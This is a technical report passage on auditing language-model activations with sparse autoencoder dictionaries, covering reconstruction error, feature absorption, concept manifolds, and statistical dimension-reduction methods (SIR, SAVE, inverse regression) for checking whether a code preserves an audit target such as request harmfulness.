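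The nonlinear error is the part of the error that the linear map cannot predict. In a layer-20 dictionary for Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 features, the linear and nonlinear errors were roughly equal. Wider dictionaries with similar sparsity had less linear error, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues inferred that the linear error contains features the dictionary has not yet learned, and that the nonlinear error contains fewer of them. When they trained a new autoencoder on each, the one trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the one trained on linear error, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. A slower, more careful search for the best feature values reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear error.

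An error that is easy to predict from X may still be impossible to predict from the code. If a dictionary shrinks every activation by a tenth, so that X̂ = 0.9X, the error is X̂/9. Anyone with the code can calculate this, so the audit loses nothing. If the dictionary instead has no feature for some direction v and omits that part of X, the error is still a linear function of X, but the code may contain nothing about v, and a target that depends on v could become unreadable. Both effects may be present in Gemma Scope. Its reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but the linear error points in a substantially different direction from X, so shrinkage cannot account for all of it.

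Some of the linear error may come from the choice of training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. On that text, the specialised dictionaries had smaller errors, and less of the remaining error was linear. This suggests a general-purpose dictionary fails to learn some directions that a narrower one can. An auditor with a narrow question could therefore reduce e by training on relevant text, though the gain may not extend to the target.

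Even the size of e is easy to misjudge. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few huge numbers put most of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary that rebuilds this direction well gets an excellent score almost regardless of how it handles everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it nearly perfectly, then

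unexplained share elsewhere ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

One set of sparse dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Measuring error against total variance therefore understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2 to 5 percent larger than the headline figure. It is about twice the headline figure in the successor, Gemma Scope 2, and nearly 100 times the headline figure in Qwen Scope. Removing the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths, which Qwen Scope's developers also filtered out during training, eliminates most of the Qwen Scope discrepancy.

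Researchers often call what a dictionary fails to explain "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers use the term for several quantities, including unexplained variance and the share of a model's computational paths that run through error terms. These quantities have different denominators, so a figure for one is not an estimate of another.

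### Feature absorption

An auditor can also miss a target when e is zero. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified a common way this happens. Suppose one concept always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". A dictionary could activate a feature for each concept whenever the word appears, but it can activate one fewer feature by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The reconstruction is equally good and the code is sparser, so training favours this solution.

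In a toy experiment, a general concept was present in 25 percent of activations, and a specific concept was present in 5 percent, always alongside the general one. The trained autoencoder's feature for the general concept stayed off whenever the specific concept was present. Its feature for the specific concept had a decoder direction that combined both concepts. An auditor reading only the general feature would miss a fifth of the general concept's occurrences, but could detect all of them with a probe that added the two features.

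The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in a layer-3 dictionary activated on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with a "starts with S" probe as the first feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. To check that the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature and found a large drop in the model's preference for the correct first letter. There was no such drop when they first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction.

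Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general features are completely off and one other feature clearly dominates.

Absorption is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on a single feature. A feature named "harmful request" could stay off for requests about bleach because a more specific feature activates instead. A probe on the whole code is much less affected, since the code still contains the signal in the other feature. Formatting can also move a signal between features. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 27 dictionaries for eight models and found that adding context or a formatting wrapper to a request caused larger recurring changes in feature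 values than small edits to its wording or punctuation. A short list of features chosen on plain requests may therefore work less well on requests with added context or formatting.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

A dictionary gives each feature one direction, but some concepts occupy a larger region. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B lie around a loop, and that those for colours, years and temperatures also form smooth, low-dimensional shapes, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards the centre of the "Thursday" examples smoothly changed the model's answers, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

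A dictionary could represent a flat loop with a few features that together span its plane, or with many features that each respond to a small stretch of it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that if only one feature may be active at a time, the number needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension of the concept. For example, if the allowed error is 10 percent of the activation's length, one feature covers directions within 5.7 degrees of its own, so covering a circle takes 32 features and a sphere in three dimensions at least 399. If several features may be active together, four are enough for the circle and six for the sphere, one for each end of each axis.

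Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that the standard training loss pushes dictionaries towards the wasteful solution, because that solution has a lower penalty. For example, if an activation of length 1 lies halfway between two axes, rebuilding it from the axes takes two feature values of 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41λ. Rebuilding it from a single feature that points in its direction takes a value of 1, for a penalty of only λ.

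Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama and found a mixture of the two solutions. Reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the manifold has dimensions, and those features overlapped. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, and so activated every ten years, while others indicated the decade. They conclude that the autoencoders preserve much of the geometry but spread it across features. As with absorption, someone who reads one feature at a time may miss the concept even though a probe on many features can recover it.

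The type of encoder also affects which concepts get their own feature. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a feature in a basic or JumpReLU encoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept whose activations lie between those of two others. A TopK encoder keeps only the most active features, which lets each feature respond to a narrower region defined by angle. But it uses the same number of features for every activation, so it is poorly suited to a mix of simple and complicated concepts. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept in one kind of dictionary might find one in another.

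### Variation spread over many directions

Absorption and scattered manifolds mostly rearrange information. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe a way in which sparsity can remove it. They model the activation during reasoning as

X = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random, spreads evenly over m other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is assumed to be perfect, with exactly one feature for each of these m + 1 directions. The feature values minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values.

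Under these assumptions, the penalty moves every value towards zero by λ/2 and sets any smaller value to zero. As m grows, b·g keeps the same total size but has less in each direction, until almost every value falls below the cutoff. The theorem states that the average squared length recovered from b·g is at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

When a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue falls from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81 percent of its squared length. The code recovers at most 48 percent of g if g spreads over 100 directions, and at most 0.3 percent if it spreads over 900. The unrecovered parts of both the cue and g go into e.

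The theorem limits how much of g survives, but an auditor might need very little of it. Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish real reasoning from text that contains only the cue. With 900 directions, each has about a 0.27 percent chance of exceeding the cutoff, so at least one does in 91 percent of reasoning cases. In this noiseless model, the auditor could detect most reasoning by checking whether any of those 900 features is active. With 2,500 directions, the same check would succeed in only about one in 700 cases. For a target that depends on the details of g, such as which steps the reasoning took, accuracy would degrade with far fewer directions.

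Ma and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their experiments and acknowledge that it simplifies both reasoning and training. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the features that best separated reasoning from other text. Between 45 and 90 percent of these features activated when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. For the remaining features they examined, a language model could write non-reasoning text that activated them and could paraphrase reasoning so that they stayed off. None met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. These results concern individual features, so a probe on the whole code might do better. But as in the coin example, a code that keeps only the cue will look sufficient wherever the cue and reasoning occur together.

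### Predicting text and reading a target

Researchers often test a dictionary by replacing X with X̂ partway through the model's computation. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports three common measures of the damage. The first is the increase in the model's average log loss on next-token prediction, and the second is the divergence between its predictions with and without the replacement. The third, "loss recovered", rescales the loss so that 0 percent matches replacing X with zeros and 100 percent matches the original model.

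Engels and colleagues used substitution to test whether the model's predictions depend on the nonlinear error. They added either the linear or the nonlinear part of e back to the reconstruction, and each improved predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The part that is hard for dictionaries to learn therefore affects the model's predictions, though this does not show that it matters for any given audit.

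A dictionary can pass the substitution test and still lose the target. If omitting a direction raises the loss by one nat, but only on one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 nats. A dictionary can also fail the test while preserving the target. If its reconstruction swapped the same two numbers in every activation, the rest of the model might fail badly because its weights were trained on the original order, but a probe newly fitted to the reconstructions would work as well as before.

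Dictionaries matched on sparsity and reconstruction error can also differ in what a probe can read from them. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proved that two reconstructions can have equal error and equally sparse codes while each is better than the other for some target. Deshpande then trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small with an extra penalty for changing the predictions of linear probes. Across three runs, the penalty reduced the distortion in those predictions by 10.6 to 11.4 percent, averaged over arbitrary targets, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Distortion clearly fell for 67 to 69 percent of random targets but clearly rose for 9 to 10 percent.

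Not all the other measures improved with it. On ordinary text, substitution changed the model's predictions slightly less than with the standard dictionaries. But on a test in which the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. In a comparison on another model, probes restricted to five features also did slightly worse. Deshpande concludes that researchers should measure the performance of refitted probes, the behaviour of the original model and the clarity of individual features separately.

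Two other comparisons support this advice. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B and found almost no correlation between reconstruction error and two measures of how well the combined effects of features account for the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which cut the remaining reconstruction error for Qwen-2.5-7B by a third. But when they fitted probes to 20 features from each dictionary on four text-classification tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model tested.

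## Finding the directions a question needs

A free direction harms an audit only if the target depends on it, so an auditor needs to know which directions in X the target depends on. Statisticians have several ways to estimate these directions from labelled examples. Most don't need a formula linking the directions to the target, but they make assumptions about how X varies.

### The central subspace

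Let B be a matrix whose d columns are directions in activation space. BᵀX is then a list of d projections, each the dot product of X with one direction. The directions are sufficient for Y if

Y ⊥ X | BᵀX

which is Cook's statement (iii) with a linear reduction. Many sets of directions satisfy this, because adding directions to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some directions. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, define the central subspace as the intersection of all the sufficient subspaces. If harm depends on x₁ + x₂ and on x₅, for example, the central subspace has two dimensions, whatever formula combines the two projections.

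The intersection is itself sufficient under mild conditions, for instance if X varies continuously over a convex region. Activations don't strictly meet this condition, because a model accepts only finitely many prompts. Almost any single direction gives each prompt's activation a different value, so almost every direction is sufficient on its own. Two different lines through the origin meet only at the origin, so the intersection contains no direction. This is another form of the earlier problem that exact sufficiency is very easy to achieve. The usual solution is to treat the observed activations as a sample from a smooth distribution.

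### The central sigma-field

Directions can also keep more than the target needs. If harm depends only on the size of x₁, the central subspace is the x₁ direction, but |x₁| would be enough. Lee, Li and Chiaromonte (2013), in *A General Theory for Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, use sigma-fields to define a smallest reduction that need not be linear. Roughly, a sigma-field is the set of all yes/no questions you can answer from a given piece of information. For example, "is x₁ above 3?" is in the sigma-field of X but not in that of |x₁|, because the answer depends on the sign of x₁.

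A sigma-field G contained in the sigma-field generated by X is sufficient if Y ⊥ X | G. Lee and colleagues prove that there is a smallest sufficient sigma-field, called the central sigma-field, which every other one contains. The proof needs one technical condition on the distributions of X given each value of Y, and this condition always holds for a yes/no target.

For such a target, let p(X) be the probability of a yes given X. This number is sufficient, and by statement (ii) anyone with a sufficient reduction can work it out. The central sigma-field is therefore the set of questions that can be answered from p(X). For an ideal predictor, a code Z is sufficient exactly when p(X) is a function of Z.

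### Sliced inverse regression

Ker-Chau Li introduced sliced inverse regression (SIR) in 1991. Ordinary regression predicts Y from X, which is difficult when X has 2,048 numbers. SIR reverses the problem and estimates how the average of X changes with Y, which is easier because Y is usually a single number. The method has five steps:

1. Standardise the activations. With μ the average of X and Σ its covariance matrix, compute X̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(X − μ). Every direction in X̃ has variance 1.
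2. Sort the examples into h groups with similar values of Y. If Y is a category, the categories are the groups.
3. Average X̃ within each group s. Call the result mₛ, and let ρₛ be the group's share of the examples.
4. Form the matrix V = Σₛ ρₛ mₛmₛᵀ (here Σₛ means a sum over groups) and take its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions along which the group averages differ most.
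5. Multiply each eigenvector by Σ^(−1/2) to turn it back into a direction for the original X.

SIR relies on the linearity condition, which requires E(X | BᵀX) to be a linear function of BᵀX when B spans the central subspace. This means that the average of every other part of X changes linearly with the relevant projections. Under this condition, and with unlimited data, every direction SIR finds lies in the central subspace, although SIR may not recover the whole subspace.

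Without the condition, SIR can return a direction outside the central subspace. Suppose x₁ is standard normal, x₂ equals x₁² − 1 plus independent noise, and Y is yes when |x₁| exceeds 1 and no otherwise. x₁ alone determines Y, so the central subspace is the x₁ direction. But x₁ averages zero in both groups, while x₂ averages about 1.53 in the yes group and −0.71 in the no group. SIR therefore returns the x₂ direction instead of x₁.

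### Do activations meet the linearity condition?

The condition holds for elliptical distributions, such as the normal, in which points of equal density form ellipsoids. Ghojogh and colleagues note that only elliptical distributions satisfy it for every possible B. They also repeat Li's argument that it usually holds approximately, because low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look normal. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2018) report in *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* that statisticians in the field regard the condition as mild.

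Measurements are mixed on whether activations in language models are normally distributed. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that hidden states are mostly single-peaked and roughly normal, apart from a few extreme outliers. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that individual neurons in a Llama model, within one concept class at a time, had average skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution. But in *RDQ* (2026), the residual stream of Llama 3 8B failed a normality test at 27 of 32 layers, and the distribution at one layer had two peaks. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Residual connections carry departures from normality forward, so these departures may accumulate across layers.

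None of these results tests the linearity condition. A distribution can fail a normality test and still be elliptical, and neurons that each look normal can have a joint distribution that isn't elliptical. The smooth shapes that Bhalla and colleagues found for years and temperatures are a more specific concern, because a curved shape can produce the kind of relationship that caused SIR's error in the example with x₂. An auditor can check for such curves by plotting other directions in X against the estimated projections.

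Extreme outliers are easier to handle because many occur on the first token, which the auditor can leave out. New architectures may not remove these outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the outliers reappeared in that channel.

Codes are much less likely than activations to meet the condition, because a feature that is zero on 199 out of 200 tokens has a distribution that is far from elliptical. It therefore makes sense to estimate the directions on X and then examine the code.

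### Yes/no targets

Most audit targets in this report have two answers, so SIR has two groups and can find at most one direction. After standardisation, the weighted average of the group averages is zero, so with two groups, both averages lie on a single line through the origin. In general, h groups give at most h − 1 directions. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) states this limit for classification with any number of classes.

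For two groups, the direction is Fisher's linear discriminant:

u ∝ Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for yes and no, and Σ_W is the covariance within the groups. (SIR standardises with the overall covariance but gives the same direction.) The cruder probe from the first section uses μ₁ − μ₀, which ignores correlations. Suppose X consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 within both groups. The average of x₁ is 1 higher for yes than for no, and the average of x₂ is the same for both. For normal data, the difference of averages, (1, 0), gives an AUROC of 0.76. Fisher's direction, which is proportional to (1, −0.8), gives 0.88 because subtracting 0.8x₂ cancels much of the noise in x₁.

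As noted earlier, one weighted sum of X is sufficient if both groups are normal with the same covariance. Fisher's direction supplies the weights. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) gives the log-odds of a yes in this case as

log [p(X) / (1 − p(X))] = a + (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ X

where a is a constant. The probability depends on X only through this projection. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification*, reach the same conclusion by another route. The linearity condition also holds here, even though the two groups together are not elliptical.

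*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that, given unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction as SIR in this model, and that no other score has a higher AUROC. An auditor who fits a linear probe to a yes/no target is therefore already doing much the same thing as SIR. SIR offers something new mainly when the target has more than two values.

### When the group averages are equal

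Now suppose X is standard normal in every direction and Y is yes when |x₁| exceeds 1. About 32 percent of cases are yes, so the uncertainty about Y is 0.90 bits, and knowing X removes all of it. The distribution is elliptical, so the linearity condition holds. But each group is symmetric around zero, so both averages are zero, V is a matrix of zeros, and SIR finds no directions. A linear probe would also do no better than guessing.

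The groups do differ in spread. The variance of x₁ is about 0.29 in the no group and 2.53 in the yes group, while every other direction has variance 1 in both. Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) uses this difference. It standardises and groups the data as SIR does, computes the covariance matrix Vₛ of each group, and takes the leading eigenvectors of

M = Σₛ ρₛ (I − Vₛ)²

where I is the identity matrix. In this example, the entry of M for x₁ is 0.683 × (1 − 0.29)² + 0.317 × (1 − 2.53)², or about 1.08, and every other entry is zero. SAVE therefore recovers x₁ exactly.

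Lee and colleagues summarise the standard result that the SIR directions lie within the SAVE directions, which lie within the central subspace. For the SAVE directions to lie within the central subspace, the linearity condition must hold, and the covariance of X given the relevant projections must not depend on their values.

SAVE also needs far more data, because it estimates a covariance matrix for each group. With 2,048 numbers per activation, each matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. If the auditor has 500 harmful examples, the estimated variance in that group is zero along at least 1,549 directions, and SAVE will treat each as a large difference in spread.

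Chen and colleagues designed a method for classification that avoids the one-direction limit and doesn't need the linearity condition. It searches for the projection whose distribution differs most between the classes, then for another at right angles to it, and so on until no difference remains. In the example, the method would find x₁, because its distribution differs between the groups even though its average does not.

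A difference in covariance also changes which probe an auditor should use. *WAQS* (2026) shows that the best decision boundary between two normally distributed classes with different covariances is quadratic, so a linear probe is not enough.

### Graded labels

More detailed labels can help SIR find directions it would miss with a yes/no label. In the earlier example, where X is 2 for weapons requests, −2 for fraud and 0 for harmless ones, X averages 0 for both harmful and harmless requests. If reviewers record the kind of harm, the three group averages are 2, −2 and 0, and SIR finds the direction. With a five-point severity scale, which has five groups, SIR can find up to four directions.

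Ghojogh and colleagues state that if Ỹ is a coarser version of Y, such as a severity score cut into yes and no, the central subspace for Ỹ lies inside the one for Y. The subspace for finer labels therefore includes every direction needed for the yes/no target. It can also include unneeded directions, such as one that separates weapons from fraud, which a code could discard without harming the original audit. Reviewers can also record several labels per request, such as topic and severity. *A selective review of sufficient dimension reduction for multivariate response regression* (2022) covers methods for that case.

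Graded labels don't help if the averages stay equal at every grade. Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, simulated a target equal to x₁⁴ plus noise, with X standard normal. They measured the distance between the estimated and true directions, which is 0 if they match and 1.41 if they are at right angles. With 100 examples of 10 numbers each, the average distance was 0.90 for SIR and 0.32 for SAVE. With 300 examples of 30 numbers each, SIR's average distance was still 0.90.

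### How many labels the methods need

SIR also needs many more labelled examples than X has dimensions. Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On Consistency and Sparsity for Sliced Inverse Regression in High Dimensions*, showed that when the number of dimensions k grows along with the number of examples n, the SIR estimate converges to the truth, under technical conditions, if and only if k/n tends to zero. If k/n tends to a positive value instead, the expected angle between the estimated and true directions does not shrink to zero as n grows.

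A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose both groups are normal, the auditor already knows that their covariance is the identity, and the averages are two standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, random error in the two averages tilts the estimated direction by an angle θ, where

tan θ ≈ √(k/n)

In 2,048 dimensions, the angle is about 45 degrees with 2,048 labels, 18 degrees with 20,480 and 6 degrees with 204,800. The best possible AUROC here is 0.92. A direction tilted by 45 degrees gives about 0.84, and one tilted by 18 degrees gives about 0.91. A moderately wrong direction can therefore still make a good probe, but it is a poor guide to exactly what a code must keep.

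Rare targets are harder because the smaller group of examples limits accuracy. With 200 harmful examples and any number of harmless ones, the angle is at least about 58 degrees and the AUROC is at most about 0.77.

In practice, the auditor also has to estimate the covariance. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), the covariance matrices had between 2.4 and 4.7 million free parameters, and errors in them carried over to the direction of the probe. Shrinkage reduces this problem by replacing Σ_W with

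(1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI

where τ is the average variance per dimension and γ is between 0 and 1. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* describes this family of probes. At γ = 0 the result is Fisher's direction, and at γ = 1 it is the plain difference of averages. Intermediate values accept some bias in return for less random error.

Another approach assumes that only a few inputs matter. Lin and colleagues rank the inputs by how much their group averages vary, keep the highest-ranked ones and run SIR on those. They prove that this works with more inputs than examples if the directions and the covariance matrix are sparse enough. Tan and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant inputs to zero. With k inputs and n examples, the error in their estimated covariance matrices grows only with √(log k / n), so going from 2,048 inputs to 16,000 raises the logarithm from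 7.6 to 9.7.

Sparsity and linearity seem to suit different inputs. Superposition spreads a concept over many of the numbers in X, so few of them are likely to be irrelevant. Sparsity is more plausible for a code, since a target may depend on only a few features, but the code's many zeros make the linearity condition implausible. Selecting a handful of dictionary features therefore requires other methods.

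Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence*, develop estimators based on group averages and on group variances. They prove that these converge without assuming sparsity, as long as the number of dimensions, k, grows more slowly than the number of labels, n. This improves on earlier convergence results, but the estimators still need more labels than dimensions.

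### Nonlinear and neural estimators

Lee and colleagues also extended SIR to nonlinear reductions with generalised SIR (GSIR), which uses functions of X instead of directions and doesn't need the linearity condition. For a yes/no target, its population version gives a single function, p(X) up to a shift and rescaling. In the example where Y is yes when |x₁| exceeds 1, this function separates the groups perfectly.

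The drawback is slower learning. *On Sharpened Convergence Rate of Generalized Sliced Inverse Regression* (Choi, Tang and Li, 2026) proves that the error of GSIR can shrink almost as fast as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of examples. The best earlier result was n^(−1/4). Halving the error therefore takes about 8 times as many examples instead of 16. Neither rate depends on the number of dimensions, but both assume a sufficiently smooth relationship between X and Y.

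Neural networks can estimate either kind of reduction. Tang and Li (2025), in *Belted and Ensembled Neural Network for Linear and Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, train a network with one narrow layer, the "belt", through which all information about Y must pass. If the belt is the first layer and is linear, its outputs are projections that estimate the central subspace. If it comes later, its outputs are a nonlinear reduction. The layers after the belt predict several transformations of Y, so that the reduction captures the whole distribution of Y and not only its average. The average of a yes/no target determines its whole distribution, so for such a target the method is an ordinary neural probe with a bottleneck.

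Xu and Yu prove that a network with a limited number of directions in its first layer recovers the directions that determine the average of Y, again without the linearity condition. In the simulation with x₁⁴ and 100 examples, the network's estimate was on average 0.14 from the true direction, less than half the distance for SAVE. Their theorem assumes noise of constant variance, which rules out most yes/no targets, and the simulations used at most 30 dimensions.

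### Applications to language models

No published study appears to have applied SIR or SAVE by name to a language model's activations or to the codes of its dictionary. The closest work, *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026), compares five ways to estimate a concept's subspace. One is linear discriminant analysis, which extends Fisher's direction to several classes. Another is centroid PCA, which takes the principal components of the class averages, as SIR does, but without the standardisation.

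*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) uses reduced-rank regression to find a few directions in a language model's embeddings that predict brain activity in people listening to speech. To test whether the directions generalise, the researchers estimated them on all but one listener and used them to predict the remaining listener's brain activity. Brain recordings provide many numerical targets, so this method can find more directions than it could with a yes/no label.

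### The containment check

Once an auditor has a sufficient set of directions B, there is a direct way to examine a code. If the projections BᵀX can be computed from Z, then Z is sufficient for Y. The proof for a yes/no target takes three steps:

1. Since B is sufficient, p(X) depends only on the projections, so p(X) = r(BᵀX) for some function r.
2. By assumption, BᵀX = g(Z) for some function g, so p(X) = r(g(Z)).
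3. The encoder computes Z from X, so the probability of a yes given Z is the average of p(X) over all activations with that code. Each of them has the same value, r(g(Z)), so the average is r(g(Z)) too. The probability given Z therefore equals the probability given X, which is statement (ii).

For other targets, the same argument applies to the probability of each possible set of answers.

To run the check, the auditor estimates B from labelled activations, fits a function g that predicts BᵀX from Z, and measures g's error on new activations. Fitting g doesn't require labels, so the auditor can use millions of ordinary activations. The function should be simple, because an exact code almost always identifies the prompt, so a complicated enough g would let nearly any code pass. A linear function is a natural choice. The decoder is already linear and predicts the projections as BᵀX̂, with error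 Bᵀe, but a linear function fitted to the projections will usually do better.

The prediction will rarely be perfect, so the auditor needs to know how much error is tolerable. Suppose the log-odds of harm are s = u·X + a, as in the model with two normal groups, and the code gives an estimate ŝ. The probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the log-odds, and it follows that the two forecasts diverge by at most (s − ŝ)²/8 nats. Averaging over activations gives

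sufficiency gap ≤ E[(s − ŝ)²] / 8

If the root-mean-square error in the log-odds is 0.4, the gap is at most 0.02 nats, and the earlier bound limits the extra error to 10 percentage points. If ŝ is a linear function of Z, the same limit applies to logistic regression on the code. When the auditor uses the decoder's prediction, s − ŝ equals u·e, so a large reconstruction error does no harm if it is at right angles to u.

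Rare hostile requests hardly affect this average, so the auditor should also measure the error on known harmful requests separately.

An insufficient code can pass the check if B is missing a direction. For example, suppose Y is yes whenever |x₁| exceeds 1. SIR then returns no directions, so the code has nothing to predict and every code passes. A test of whether X improves predictions made from Z does not depend on B in this way.

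A sufficient code can also fail to predict the projections. In the same example, a code that stores |x₁| is sufficient but loses the sign of x₁. For a yes/no target, the auditor can avoid this problem by fitting a flexible probe to estimate p(X) and checking whether the code predicts that estimate instead of the projections. With the true p(X) and no restriction on g, a code passes this version of the test exactly when it is sufficient.

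## Choosing the features that matter

A 500-token reply produces about 40,000 feature values, so an auditor usually wants a short list of features to read in place of the whole code. Let S be the list and Z_S the values of the features on it. The list loses nothing if

Y ⊥ Z | Z_S

This is the sufficiency condition again, with the list in place of the code and the code in place of the activation. For an ideal predictor, the losses at the two steps add up:

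I(X;Y|Z_S) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(Z;Y|Z_S)

The first term on the right is the loss from the encoder and the second is the loss from the list, so a sufficient code can still yield a bad list.

### Why SIR suits codes badly

SIR, which finds directions from group averages, doesn't shorten the list of features by itself. For a yes/no target, it returns a single weighted sum that usually gives every feature some weight. It also needs the covariance of every pair of features. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, and many rare features never appear together in the labelled data.

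Codes are also unlikely to meet SIR's linearity condition, since feature values are never negative and mostly zero. Suppose one feature is 0 when a request does not mention weapons (80 percent of requests), 1 when it mentions them in passing (10 percent) and 2 when it asks for a weapon (10 percent), and only the last group is harmful. A second feature, for military history, is 1 on half of the passing mentions and 0 otherwise. It adds no information about harm once the first feature is known. But its average goes up and then down as the first feature rises, which breaks the linearity condition. SIR then returns a direction proportional to (1, −0.97), and the auditor would wrongly put military history on the list.

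### Inverse regression for word counts

Word counts are also non-negative and mostly zero, and statisticians have a version of inverse regression designed for them. It is the closest worked-out precedent for feature codes. Taddy (2010), in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis*, treats a document of m words as m independent draws from a vocabulary. If the document's target value is y, each draw produces word j with probability

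q_j = exp(α_j + yφ_j) / Σ_l exp(α_l + yφ_l)

Here α_j reflects how common the word is in general, and the loading φ_j reflects how its frequency changes with the target. Let x_j be the number of times word j appears. For a yes/no target, the α_j cancel when we compare the two answers:

log [P(x | yes) / P(x | no)] = Σ_j φ_j x_j − m·c

where c is the same for every document. The probability of a yes therefore depends on the counts only through the score Σ_j φ_j x_j and the length m. Thousands of counts reduce to two numbers, and a word whose loading is zero drops out of the score. Taddy encourages zeros with a penalty of s·log(1 + |φ_j|/r) on each loading, where s and r are constants. Compared with the lasso, the standard penalty proportional to |φ_j|, this shrinks large loadings less.

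Taddy tested the method on speeches by 529 members of the US Congress, using counts of 1,000 phrases. After fitting on 200 members, it misclassified the party of 11 percent of the others, compared with 24 percent for an ordinary lasso regression. Some of the gap comes from the penalty, since a direct regression with Taddy's penalty misclassified 15 to 19 percent. All these rates may be too low, because earlier researchers had picked the 1,000 phrases for how sharply they divided the parties.

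*Distributed Multinomial Regression* (Taddy, 2015) reports a larger test. Its method fits a separate regression for each word so that many computers can share the work. The data were 215,879 Yelp reviews with a vocabulary of 13,938 words, and the task was to predict readers' votes for "funny", "useful" and "cool". One score plus the review's length predicted the votes on new reviews slightly better than the full set of word counts did (an R² of 0.316 against 0.308 for "funny"). Both predictions also used other facts about the review, such as its star rating.

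The score was a single number, but many words contributed to it. In the fit to all the reviews, 1,785 words had non-zero loadings for "funny" and 884 for "useful". A reduction can be minimal in the statistical sense and still involve too many words for a person to read.

### What carries over to codes

An auditor could count the tokens in a reply on which each feature is active and treat these counts like word counts. That ignores how strongly each feature is active, but the same algebra can include it. Suppose the features are independent given the target, and that each is zero with some probability and otherwise follows an exponential distribution. The log-odds of a yes are then

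a + Σ_j (b_j·1[z_j > 0] + c_j·z_j)

where 1[z_j > 0] is 1 if feature j is active and 0 otherwise. A feature belongs on the list if the target changes how often it is active or how strongly.

The independence assumption is harder to apply to features. Taddy points out that the model treats every word as a separate observation, so its precision grows with the number of words instead of the number of documents. The gain in precision is large if the assumption is roughly right. But a feature that is active on one token is often active on the next, so 40,000 feature values contain much less evidence than 40,000 independent draws. Taddy's last step, an ordinary regression of the target on the score, can correct the resulting overconfidence but can't recover a feature the model wrongly dropped.

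The model also cannot represent features that matter only in combination. A feature that is equally common in both groups gets essentially no weight, even if it would help interpret another feature. Feature absorption makes such combinations likely, because a general feature's activation can depend on which specific features are active.

### Ranking by the difference in averages

The simplest way to make a short list is to compare each feature's average on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones and keep the features that differ most. This method has the same weakness and some others.

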